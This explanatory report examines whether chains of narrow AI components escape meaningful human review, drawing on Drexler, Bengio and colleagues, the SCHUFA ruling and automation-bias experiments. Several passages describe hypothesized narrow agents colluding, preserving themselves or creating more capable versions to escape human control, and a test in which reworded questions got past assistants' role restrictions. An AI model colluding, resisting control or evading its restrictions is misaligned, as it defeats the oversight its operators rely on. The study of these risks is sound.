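# Can many narrow AI components add up to unreviewed autonomous behavior?

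## The argument that narrow components keep machine learning safe

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out every rule. Much of the resulting software consists of narrow components, which are models or programs that each have one bounded function, such as sorting, scoring, detecting or summarizing, inside a larger system. A bank's lending system may contain a model that reads documents, another that estimates the chance of default and another that flags possible fraud. A car may have one program that finds lane markings and another that plans a path.

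A common safety argument is that if each model can do only its own small job, and no small job is dangerous, then the system should be roughly as safe as ordinary software, and the people who run it will go on making the decisions that matter. This argument has some official standing. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, exempts certain systems that perform only a narrow procedural task from its rules for high-risk AI. The argument makes a good deal of sense, but it could fail at several separate points.

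Components form a *chain* when the output of one is an input to the next, with or without people in between. For example, one program transcribes a phone call to a clinic, another summarizes the transcript, and a third ranks the summary by urgency. *Autonomy* is the extent to which a system acts without a person approving each step. It comes in degrees and implies nothing about minds or motives. A lift that returns to the ground floor at night has a little autonomy. A *system of systems*, as the engineer Mark Maier defines it, is an assembly whose parts can work usefully on their own and whose owners run them at least partly for their own purposes. Air travel is an example, since airlines, airports and weather services all have business apart from one another. A car engine doesn't qualify, because parts such as pistons aren't useful on their own.

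The argument would rule out *unreviewed autonomous behavior*, in which an assembled system takes a consequential action and nobody who could have changed the outcome examined the case.

### Four senses of "narrow"

Calling a component narrow can mean any of four things. It is narrow *in training* when its developers trained it only on examples of one task. It is narrow *in capability* when it can do little beyond one task, however someone prompts or modifies it. It is narrow *in permissions* when the surrounding system lets it read only certain data and take only certain actions. It is narrow *in assigned use* when its operator has given it one job, even if it could do others.

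In older systems, the four senses of "narrow" tended to go together. A program that was trained only on labelled chest scans and returns a single number is narrow in every sense. A general language model instructed to summarize referral letters is narrow in its assigned use, but possibly in no other sense.

Components with narrow jobs are now commonly built on general-purpose models. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the most competent systems in any one domain are now general ones, and that developers who want a specialist typically fine-tune a general model by training it further on examples from the domain. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) notes that language models inside larger AI systems "perform a small number of specialized tasks repetitively and with little variation", and proposes that smaller models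 could do many of these jobs well enough at lower cost. This would bring a component's capability somewhat closer to its assigned job, but a small language model is not necessarily a narrow one. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), any system based on a general-purpose model is itself general-purpose. A component used only to summarize text can therefore be narrow in its assigned job and still count as general-purpose because of the model it runs on.

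An experiment by Michaud and colleagues shows that a developer who wants a model with a single skill may have to train it well beyond that skill. They trained small neural networks on an artificial puzzle, which was to tell whether a chosen set of binary digits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Four easy versions used 4 digits each, and a hard version combined all four sets, for a total of 16 digits. When the training data mixed the easy versions with the hard one, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard version within two billion examples. When the data contained only the hard version, none of the 40 did.

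The same researchers then tried to narrow a broad network by deleting the neurons that mattered least to a skill they wanted to keep. They could often still recover part of an unwanted skill with a little more training. Results varied between networks, and an extra round of training that pushed the network to use fewer neurons removed the unwanted skill far more thoroughly. The researchers call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to be trained on a broad range of text. This is a toy result, but it gives a reason not to infer what a model can do from what its developers wanted it to do.

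Assigned use is the weakest of the four limits. An operator usually imposes it through a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) used such prompts to turn each of 20 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) into 21 single-purpose assistants, such as a medical scheduler. Each prompt set out a role, lists of allowed and forbidden behavior, and sample refusals. The researchers then sent the assistants factual multiple-choice questions unrelated to the job. With questions in English, the largest Qwen-3 model refused 99% of them and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 refused 25%. When another model reworded the questions to look like part of the job, the refusal rates fell to 29% and under 2%.

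This evidence is limited. A scheduling assistant that answers a chemistry question harms nobody, the test measured what models said rather than what they did, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may keep to a role better. Still, the tested models varied greatly in how well they did so. A component instructed to do one job will tend to do that job, but how strongly depends on the model and the input it receives.

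Permissions, by contrast, do not rely on the model's behavior. A summarizer without access to email cannot send any, whatever text it receives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts "least privilege" first among ten principles for managing AI agents. This long-standing rule of computer security holds that a program should have only the access its task requires. For a general model in a small role, permissions are probably the firmest limit available. But they restrict only what a component does directly, not what other components or people do with its output.

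### Drexler's case for bounded services

K. Eric Drexler developed the argument most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Much earlier work on AI risk had pictured advanced AI as a single agent that pursues goals in the world and improves itself. Drexler instead proposed "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of services that each perform some task. Some services develop others, so the collection can eventually do anything a general agent could do, without any single service having to cover that whole range or pursue goals of its own. Drexler offered this both as a description of how developers already worked and as advice on how they should continue.

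Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, outputs a translation and stops. It would translate better if it knew chemistry, history and psychology, and Drexler sees no danger in supplying that knowledge: "Bounding task focus does not require bounding world knowledge". Training that rewards both good translations and efficient computation would direct all the knowledge toward translating, since computation spent on anything else is wasted.

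Drexler's argument therefore does not depend on narrow capability, which makes it more durable than it might first appear. A general model in a single role is close to what he had in mind, but one difference seems important. In his account, optimization keeps a service on task because developers select against activity that takes effort and adds nothing. An operator who writes a prompt for an off-the-shelf general model does no such selection, so the model's focus comes only from its original training and the prompt.

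He also works through a harder case, a system that designs machinery. A conversational front end turns a client's wishes into an informal description, which another stage translates into technical specifications. The core then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications, and a shared library keeps useful results for later projects. Designs that pass screening may then be built. Together, these parts converse, plan and model the world, the same combination that worries people about a single powerful agent. Yet no part has the task of improving itself or of steering the world toward a preferred state. People guide the process throughout, because finding out what the client wants is part of design.

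Much of this is ordinary engineering practice, and the engineering reasons for confinement hold up without any theory of superintelligence:

- **Bounded outputs.** If a component can return only one of five labels, engineers can work out in advance what the rest of the system should do with each of them, including the wrong ones. Free text is harder to contain in this way, since its form is fixed and its content is not.
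- **Separate testing.** Testers can examine a component alone and in several test settings. Drexler adds that this avoids an ambiguity: inside a larger agent with its own goals, the same function might come with an incentive to deceive the people testing it.
- **Easy replacement.** Engineers can trace a fault to one part and swap that part, and they can reuse a well-tested part in a new product, though the part then leaves its old test conditions behind.

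Casper and colleagues list building systems from smaller verified components as one approach to AI that is "safe by design". They add that safe-by-design methods are not yet common or practical for the most advanced systems.

Drexler's argument depends on the role people play. He accepts that the need for speed will shift some control to machines, as in missile guidance and financial trading. But he argues that strategic choices usually allow time to deliberate, and that a system able to make an excellent decision could instead offer people a set of excellent options. He expects senior decision makers to keep their authority, if only because they would gain little by giving it up.

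Drexler is more careful than some people who use the argument. He writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, that unwanted interactions among services will probably be routine, and that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behavior. He expects developers to meet small failures of this kind before large ones and to learn from them. Critics have doubted that a system of coupled services would stay free of goals, and that dispute has its own literature.

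### Bengio and colleagues on narrow agents

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, are much more worried but still see a place for narrow systems. They divide agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree: *affordances*, the actions open to a system; *goal-directedness*, its tendency to prefer some outcomes and pursue them; and *intelligence*, its knowledge and its ability to reason with it. They hold that a system needs all three to pose the danger of escaping human control, so removing any one would remove most of that danger.

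Narrowing restricts two of the three, intelligence and affordances. Developers first restrict intelligence, either by training a system on limited data for one task or by distilling it from a general model, which means training a smaller model to reproduce part of what a larger one does. They then restrict affordances to the specialized domain, such as driving a car or operating a drug-discovery robot. A separate system with no goals of its own could also block proposed actions that it estimates might cause harm. Bengio and colleagues judge that if developers also choose a domain that gives the system no expertise in persuasion or hacking, it "cannot by itself escape human control", even if it outperforms every human at its own task.

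Even if a narrow agent is safe by itself, several with complementary skills might collude, particularly if they act to preserve themselves. Nobody would need to program them to do this. Two competent systems may cooperate in ways that harm people if that makes it easier for each to reach its objectives. A narrow agent might also find a way to create more capable versions of itself. For these reasons, Bengio and colleagues regard AI with no agency as the safest kind.

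Drexler is much less worried about collusion than Bengio and colleagues are. He thinks it is fragile and easy to disrupt by using many diverse systems that hold different information, keep no memory between problems and, in some cases, have the job of criticizing one another. He also notes that a fixed function cannot negotiate. The two positions are closer than they look, since Bengio and colleagues are concerned with agents that have goals and Drexler with assemblies deliberately designed for diversity. But Drexler also lists similarity among the systems as a condition that makes collusion easier. If every "specialist" in an assembly is the same language model with a different prompt, the systems are quite similar, and the assembly meets his conditions less well than the variety of roles would suggest.

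Collusion is only one way a combination of components can go wrong, and it can happen only if the components have objectives. A chain of simple scoring programs has no objectives, but it may still decide a person's loan application before anyone looks at it.

### Two kinds of assembly

Drexler mostly has in mind a product designed by one developer, who chooses the subfunctions, has a complete list of them, can test the whole product and can withdraw it from use. Driver-assistance systems fit this description, as do coding assistants that delegate parts of a job to copies of themselves.

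Other assemblies grow out of separately owned tools. A hospital buys a program that ranks patients by urgency, an insurer runs a model that scores claims, and a software supplier connects the two so that staff don't have to enter everything twice. Each owner may have tested its own tool carefully, but possibly nobody has drawn a diagram of the combined system, and it is unclear who would have the authority to test it or switch it off. The combination is a system of systems in Maier's sense if the tools remain useful alone and their owners run them for their own purposes.

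Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI agents. When agents form a team that serves one user or one overall goal, the concerns are unsafe delegation, cascading failures and weak links. When agents serve different users, the concerns also include miscoordination, conflict and unwanted collusion. Their distinction is based on whose goals the agents serve, while the one here is based on who owns and designs the parts. If a firm rents tools from five vendors for a single workflow, for example, the tools serve one goal but have several owners. Such cases are probably common, and they matter because the engineering advantages of confinement depend on somebody being able to test and replace any part.

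### The argument in numbered premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Each part does only its bounded task.
2. No part has the ability or the authority to do serious harm.
3. Joining safe parts gives a safe whole.
4. People stand at the joints between the parts and review what matters.

Therefore the whole takes no consequential decision that nobody reviewed.

This is a reconstruction. Drexler does not assert all four premises so flatly, and his warning about coupled services amounts to a reservation about premise 3. Premises 1 and 2, if true, rule out serious harm inside a component, and premise 3, if true, rules out harm arising from the connections between components. But the conclusion is about review, and a system can be quite safe while taking many actions that nobody reviewed, as a self-driving car does whenever it steers. Premise 4 therefore bears most directly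 on the conclusion. It can also make up for a failure of premise 3 if the people stationed at the connections can detect the hazard from what they see there.

Premise 1, that each part keeps to its task, is false if a component in ordinary use does something outside its function and a later component or a person acts on the result. The premise is nearly true by design for a program that can return only a score, although the score may be wrong. For a language model restricted by a prompt, it depends on how often the model departs from its task. The off-topic answers that Lei and colleagues collected do not refute the premise, because no later component or person acted on them, but they show that an operator has to measure this rate rather than assume it.

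Premise 2 combines ability and authority, which need separate evidence. A summarizer that can overwrite the medical records it summarizes could do serious harm, and inspecting its permissions would reveal this. Authority is harder to see. A fraud score has no formal power over anyone, but if a rule freezes every account that scores above 0.9, the score in practice determines which accounts are frozen. To refute the premise, one would look for a component whose output can change a serious result when no later step can catch an error.

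Refuting premise 3 requires a case in which every part met its own specification and the whole still caused harm, so an accident caused by one broken sensor does not count. Casper and colleagues suggest that a car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe on streets full of other self-driving cars, which may not behave exactly as people do. The example is hypothetical, and they concede that such failures are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe another case, in which a system only answers questions and has no goals. Someone writes a short program that repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to achieve some aim, and then carries out the answers. Together, the unchanged system and the trivial program act as an agent.

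Premise 4 fails wherever a consequential result passes a joint with no person at it. It also fails, though this is harder to notice, where the person there lacks the information, time or authority to change the result. One such case disproves the premise as a universal claim, but whether the failure matters in practice depends on how often such cases occur and how serious their consequences are. Drexler gives a borderline example. He suggests that when time is short, the person in charge could glance down a menu the system has prepared, trust that every option is good, and pick one by instinct. Whether she has reviewed anything depends on what she could see besides the menu and whether she was free to reject every option.

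## What counts as a decision, and what counts as reviewing it

Premise 4, that people review what matters, is easy to satisfy on paper because nearly every organization that uses automated tools can name a responsible person, such as the recruiter who makes the offer or the loan officer who signs the refusal. Testing the premise first requires a definition of a decision that doesn't depend on who signed.

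### Settled outcomes

A *settled outcome* is a result that is fixed in practice, regardless of who formally approves it. Suppose a letting agent receives 80 applications for a flat and uses a program to score the applicants. The program cannot refuse anyone, but if the agent never calls applicants who score below 600, someone who scores 580 has lost the flat as soon as the program returns the score. When the agent later picks a tenant, she chooses only among those who scored 600 or higher.

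A rough test of whether a component settled an outcome is to imagine that it had returned a different output while everything else stayed the same. The component settled the outcome if the final result would have changed and no later step was likely to correct a mistake. Settling is therefore a matter of degree. If applications with low scores are refused 99 times in 100, the score settles nearly all of those cases. A score that a loan officer reads alongside bank statements and an interview might settle only the close ones. Where an application has to pass three filters, any one of them can settle a refusal, but acceptance requires all three.

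A right of appeal makes an outcome less final, but mainly for people who know there is something to appeal. When a sorting program leaves a job applicant off a shortlist, the applicant typically learns only that the employer chose someone else.

Many settled outcomes need no review. A spam filter settles thousands a day, and few people would want to check them all. The term is useful because it identifies when a review can make a difference, which is before the outcome is settled or soon enough afterwards to undo it.

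### What a reviewer needs

A *reviewed decision* is one where a person saw the case and had the time, competence, authority and independent information to change the outcome. Each condition excludes something that organizations commonly call review.

Seeing the case means looking at the individual patient or applicant. A manager who checks that the monthly refusal rate stayed near 12% has usefully supervised the system, but she hasn't reviewed any refusal.

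Independent information is information that the chain did not select. This condition is probably the easiest to overlook. If a reviewer sees only a tool's summaries, two patients with the same summary will look the same to her, however much their records differ. She therefore cannot catch a mistake that leaves no trace in the summary, even if she has the skill, the time and the authority to overrule the tool. The original file or a phone call to the person concerned may give her enough independent information, provided she also checks when the summary looks normal.

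A reviewer needs both time and competence. A radiologist with five seconds per scan could easily miss a tumor, and so could a clerk with an hour per scan.

Authority means that the reviewer can overrule the chain without asking permission or suffering for it. Even with formal authority, overriding often takes more work than approving, as when an approval takes one click and an override takes a written justification. The extra work seems to discourage corrections. In a randomized experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and also when they held more favorable views of AI.

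### Hard cases for the definition

A *default* takes effect unless somebody steps in. Say a bank's software lowers a customer's credit limit at midnight unless an employee objects that day. If the employee never opened the file, the new limit is unreviewed, even though she could have stopped it. If she studied the account and left the default alone, it is a reviewed decision. The bank's records of the two cases will be identical unless it logs which files its employees open.

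A *ranking* is much like a filter with an unmarked threshold. It formally excludes nobody, since a recruiter can always scroll down to candidate 280, but in practice she reads until she has enough good candidates. If she stops at position 35, the candidate at position 36 loses out, though nobody chose that cutoff and it changes from day to day with her workload. The candidates above the cutoff can still receive a proper review if she reads their applications and not only their scores.

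*Summaries* and other preparatory documents are a harder case, because the person does see something and may believe that she decides. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025 about their use of generative AI. The recruiters generally held that they had final authority. Yet AI tools were writing the job qualifications and interview rubrics and summarizing conversations with candidates, "often before humans realize a decision is being made". The researchers found most of the interviewees by messaging 560 people, and the interviewees spoke from memory, so the study can't show how many hiring decisions the tools changed. It does show that a recruiter's belief that she is in charge is weak evidence that she reviewed anything.

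The definition is lenient about rubrics. If a recruiter reads every application in full, with ample time and complete freedom to disagree, her decisions count as reviewed even if a language model wrote the criteria she applied and she never questioned them. The definition could also require her to have examined the criteria, but people routinely apply criteria that others wrote, so the stricter standard would exclude most human decisions too.

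If a reviewer never uses her veto, the chain may be making no mistakes, she may be unable to see them, or she may see them and not dare to object. An outside estimate of the error rate helps to tell these apart. Suppose an audit finds that 2% of a chain's outputs are wrong, and a reviewer has approved 500 in a row. We would expect about ten of those to be wrong. If errors occur independently, the chance that there were none is 0.98 to the power of 500, or roughly 1 in 24,000, so she has almost certainly approved some. An organization can also test her directly by adding a few known errors to her queue. So it makes sense to ask for authority that reviewers sometimes use. Occasional use doesn't prove that review works, but if reviewers never use their authority over many cases, that needs to be explained.

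### A hiring chain in numbers

A *filter* is the clearest case, and its effect can be large. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 50 places. An eligibility filter removes 4,000, a ranking model scores the other 6,000 and passes on the top 300, and a summarizer writes half a page about each. A hiring manager reads the summaries and picks 50.

| Step | Applications entering | Rejected | Did a person see the rejected applications? |
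|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility filter | 10,000 | 4,000 | No |
| Ranking model | 6,000 | 5,700 | No |
| Hiring manager, reading summaries | 300 | 250 | Only as summaries |

No one saw 9,700 of the 9,950 rejections (97.5%). Each tool's supplier can truthfully say that its product hires nobody, and the manager can truthfully say that she personally chose all 50 people. Premise 4 appears to hold, because a person with full authority makes the final decision.

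The other 250 rejections may not count as reviewed decisions either. If the manager relied only on the summaries, she had no independent information, so by a strict count she made no reviewed decisions, including the 50 acceptances. If she opened the full application behind every summary, and had the time and skill to judge it, she made 300 reviewed decisions, covering 3% of the applicants.

The count shows only whether a person examined the outcome, and nothing in the example implies that the chain chooses badly. A clerk with 10,000 paper applications would have spent seconds on most of them, and might have chosen worse than the ranking model does.

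A better objection is that somebody reviewed the rule. If the eligibility filter removes people without a nursing license from a competition for nursing jobs, whoever wrote it knew it would remove all of them, and reading their files would add little beyond catching data errors. Where people can predict a rule's effects, approving the rule is a fair substitute for reviewing the cases. Approving the ranking model is a much poorer substitute, because nobody can tell by inspecting a learned model which applicant it will place 301st, or why.

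Employers could partly make up for this by sampling. If the manager reads a random 100 of the 9,700 unseen applications, and 5% of those rejections were mistakes, she has a 99.4% chance of drawing at least one mistake. She would then have grounds to change the model before the next round. This gives her a good deal of control over the system, but 96.5% of the rejections would still be unseen, and the sample does nothing for the wrongly rejected people it misses. Sampling is probably enough when the stakes are low.

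### How long each case gets

Chains that pass cases to people, rather than silently rejecting them, are limited instead by the time reviewers have for each case. That time is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of cases. If a system raises 2,000 flags a day and five reviewers work seven hours each, they have 126,000 seconds in total, or 63 seconds per flag. The time for actual review is shorter, because those 63 seconds also cover opening the file, recording the result and every pause.

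Sixty-three seconds is plenty of time to check whether a photograph shows a license plate, but it seems very short for deciding whether a pattern of payments amounts to fraud. Spending ten minutes on every flag would require 48 reviewers instead of five. Five reviewers could spend that long on only 210 flags, about a tenth of the total.

Reviewers can spend their time unevenly. If they clear 1,800 easy flags in 20 seconds each, they have seven and a half minutes for each of the remaining 200. This is sensible, but somebody or something has to pick the 200. If another model does it, the chain selects which of its own outputs get a serious review, and an error that looks easy will pass in 20 seconds. The same arithmetic applies to officers who approve military targets from a machine-generated list.

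To check whether its review is real, an organization can therefore start with two figures it probably already has, the number of cases and the number of staff hours. These can sometimes show that the review isn't good, but they can't show that it is.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law firm Covington (2025) explains that "solely" means without meaningful human involvement. A chain with several owners could avoid such a rule, because the company that computes a score can claim that it makes no decision, while the company that makes the decision can cite an employee's involvement.

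The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, generally known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to meet payment commitments by assigning each person to a group with comparable characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors went into the score and how each was weighted. It also maintained that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the decisions.

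OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which declined in June 2020 to act against SCHUFA. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether computing the score could itself be an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU answered on December 7, 2023, by applying the three conditions of Article 22. First, there must be a decision, a term the court read broadly enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which was true of the score. Third, it must have legal or similarly significant effects. On this condition, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases". The court concluded that because the score plays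 a "determining role" in granting credit, establishing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

The court then considered the consequences of SCHUFA's view that scoring is only a preparatory act and the lender alone decides. Article 22 comes with a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA had this information but would not owe it to OQ, because it would have made no automated decision. The lender might owe it but generally wouldn't have it, so OQ could be left without an explanation for the refusal. The court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

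As a result, scoring of this kind is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to give one's view and to contest the decision. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law properly authorized such scoring, because the relevant provision regulates the use of scores, not their production. The CJEU set out the conditions such a national law must meet.

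In effect, the court placed the decision at the point where the outcome was settled. This report does the same, and the judgment lends that approach some authority. But the judgment doesn't quantify "strongly", and a high rate of refusal after low scores doesn't by itself prove reliance on the score, because a careful loan officer with complete information would also turn down most people whose credit is truly poor. The best evidence of reliance would come from cases where the score conflicts with other good evidence, and a finding about "almost all cases" doesn't separate those from the rest.

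The other difficulty is that the case involved a single score with a determining role. The ranking model in the hiring example has a comparable role. But a bank might combine scores from six suppliers, none of which makes much difference alone. Presumably the bank would then make the decision when it combines the scores, and the suppliers would be back in SCHUFA's original position, able to explain their scores but not obliged to. The judgment does not address such an arrangement.

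### Nominal review at Uber

A company can have human reviewers and still fail to show that its decisions involved meaningful human intervention. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes litigation over four Uber drivers whose accounts the company deactivated after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. The drivers argued that these were automated decisions without meaningful human intervention. For three of the four, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated such intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated outcome.

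These are nearly the same conditions as in the definition above. Hearing from the driver would have been the simplest way to get independent information, since the driver knows things about a canceled trip that no fraud model has recorded. But the finding is about what Uber could prove, and some reviewers may have looked carefully.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether review is nominal, because the company holds the records. In a separate case, six Uber drivers used their GDPR right of access to ask how the platform matched, priced and rated them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. Without such access, a driver can hardly find out whether anyone reviewed his case, let alone challenge the review.

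The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, but the article has not yet changed. Companies can already automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, though an equally effective human alternative can currently count against the claim of necessity. Under an explanatory passage reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a company would not be prevented from automating a decision because a human could also take it. According to a study for the European Trade Union Institute, reported by Turki, this would have strengthened Uber's position in the fraud case. The package would also give companies broader grounds to resist access requests from workers who are gathering evidence for a dispute.

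The amendment's prospects are uncertain. The digital rights group EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a draft of the member states' first compromise had dropped the change to Article 22. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, talks with the European Parliament can begin once the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. So as of early December 2026, the text that the CJEU interpreted in the SCHUFA case is still in force.

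### Experiments on automation bias

A reviewer may meet every condition on paper and still follow the machine because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of this bias in language models that audit software using a scanning program, distinguishes people's errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice, from their errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag.

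Physicians are a useful test of human review because they are trained to doubt. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning. The group with sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the accuracy of the top diagnosis alone,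 the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. Since some physicians never looked at the advice, and half of the altered group's cases came with sound advice, reading a wrong recommendation probably had a larger effect than the averages suggest. But the trial compared good advice with bad advice, not AI with no AI, so it doesn't show that the physicians would have done better alone. The model is also old. A newer one would presumably make fewer errors, but it isn't obvious that physicians would catch a larger share of them.

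An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a far bigger effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale of suspicion. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. In ordinary practice, users would probably stop trusting a product that was wrong this often, so the figures are better evidence that experts can defer heavily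 than of how often they do.

Other recent experiments found much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumor cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it appeared to make the errors more severe. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), samples from the US Military Academy and the general public also made an identification before seeing any advice. They then switched to a wrong recommendation at rates of 9.0% and 3.9%, respectively.

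Two differences help explain the gap between 7% and a fall of 60 percentage points. The pathology figure is a share of all assessments, and in most of them the expert either received no wrong advice or had no reason to switch. The mammogram figures count only the cases with wrong advice. Participants in the two lower-rate experiments also committed to an answer before seeing the recommendation, which *Trusting the Tool* describes as a known way to reduce over-reliance. An organization whose reviewers see the machine's answer first can't simply assume that its own rate is 7%.

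Hiring experiments suggest that reviewers can also adopt a tool's preference for some groups over others. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose candidates from each group at equal rates. A tool that only makes recommendations could therefore determine much of the outcome.

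Nearly all of these figures concern errors of commission. Errors of omission may matter more for chains, since filters and rankings act mainly by not showing things. A reviewer can dispute a wrong recommendation she receives, but nothing prompts the manager in the hiring example to wonder about candidate 301.

### When review catches errors

Human review can be more than a formality. Even in the mammogram experiment, very experienced readers were correct in 45.5% of the cases in which the machine was wrong. A fully automatic system would have let the machine's error through in each of those cases.

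Some of the evidence for automation bias also comes from people with little reason to try. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake or expertise in what they judged, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Others tested experts on tasks unlike their own work. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks that fitted their jobs, and the bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it under those conditions. The survey therefore attributes much of the bias in earlier studies to participants who had no incentive to review properly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists and the physicians in Pakistan showed the bias on roughly their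 own kind of work, but it is a reason to give less weight to results from paid online workers when estimating how a conscientious professional would behave.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, provides more direct counter-evidence. It tested whether physicians simply adopted what the chatbot had prepared. If they had, their notes should have looked different from those of physicians without it. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes apart, and there was no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. The trial did not plant errors, so it can't show that the physicians would have caught one, and the notes can't reveal when physicians adopted advice that matched their own view. Still, these physicians had the patient in front of them and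 could ask their own questions, which gave them independent information that the reader of a summary lacks.

Recruiters in a similar position removed a good part of an AI's bias, but not all of it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured how evenly shortlists treated men and women, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. Shortlists scored 0.791 when recruiters chose among the recommended candidates, and 0.813 when they searched for candidates without using the recommendations. Unlike the manager in the hiring example, these recruiters could also search the candidate pool themselves after seeing the recommendations, and doing so produced the fairest shortlists.

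Review also depends on how easily a person can check the output. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes research in which explanations from an AI system often increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as independent checking gets harder. It describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved without AI. Review is therefore least dependable on cases that are hard for a person to judge unaided, which are also the cases where AI help is most attractive.

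A well-designed joint would therefore give an expert the original material and have her record a judgment before she sees the machine's. It would also let her examine cases the chain didn't select, and make overriding the machine no harder than approving its output. None of this requires new technology, but it takes staff time, which the organization often bought the tools to save. The recruiters in Surati and colleagues' study reported only marginal gains in efficiency even without such safeguards, and many felt pressure from above to use AI anyway. An employer that added the safeguards could easily find that the chain saved nothing, and might drop them before it dropped the chain.

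## Emergence: when safe parts make an unsafe whole

Premise 3, that joining safe parts gives a safe whole, is false if every part can meet its specification while the whole still does harm. Engineers know of a fair number of such cases, mostly from systems without machine learning, and they generally call this *emergence*. The word has several meanings, some of which have little to do with safety.

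### Weak and strong emergence

In the loosest sense, a property is emergent if the whole has it and no part does. The UK National Infrastructure Commission's *Emergent failure in infrastructure systems*, for example, uses the term for integrated transport as well as unwanted failures. In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), the philosopher David Chalmers objects that filing cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of emergent properties in this sense. Nearly every assembly would have some, most of them harmless.

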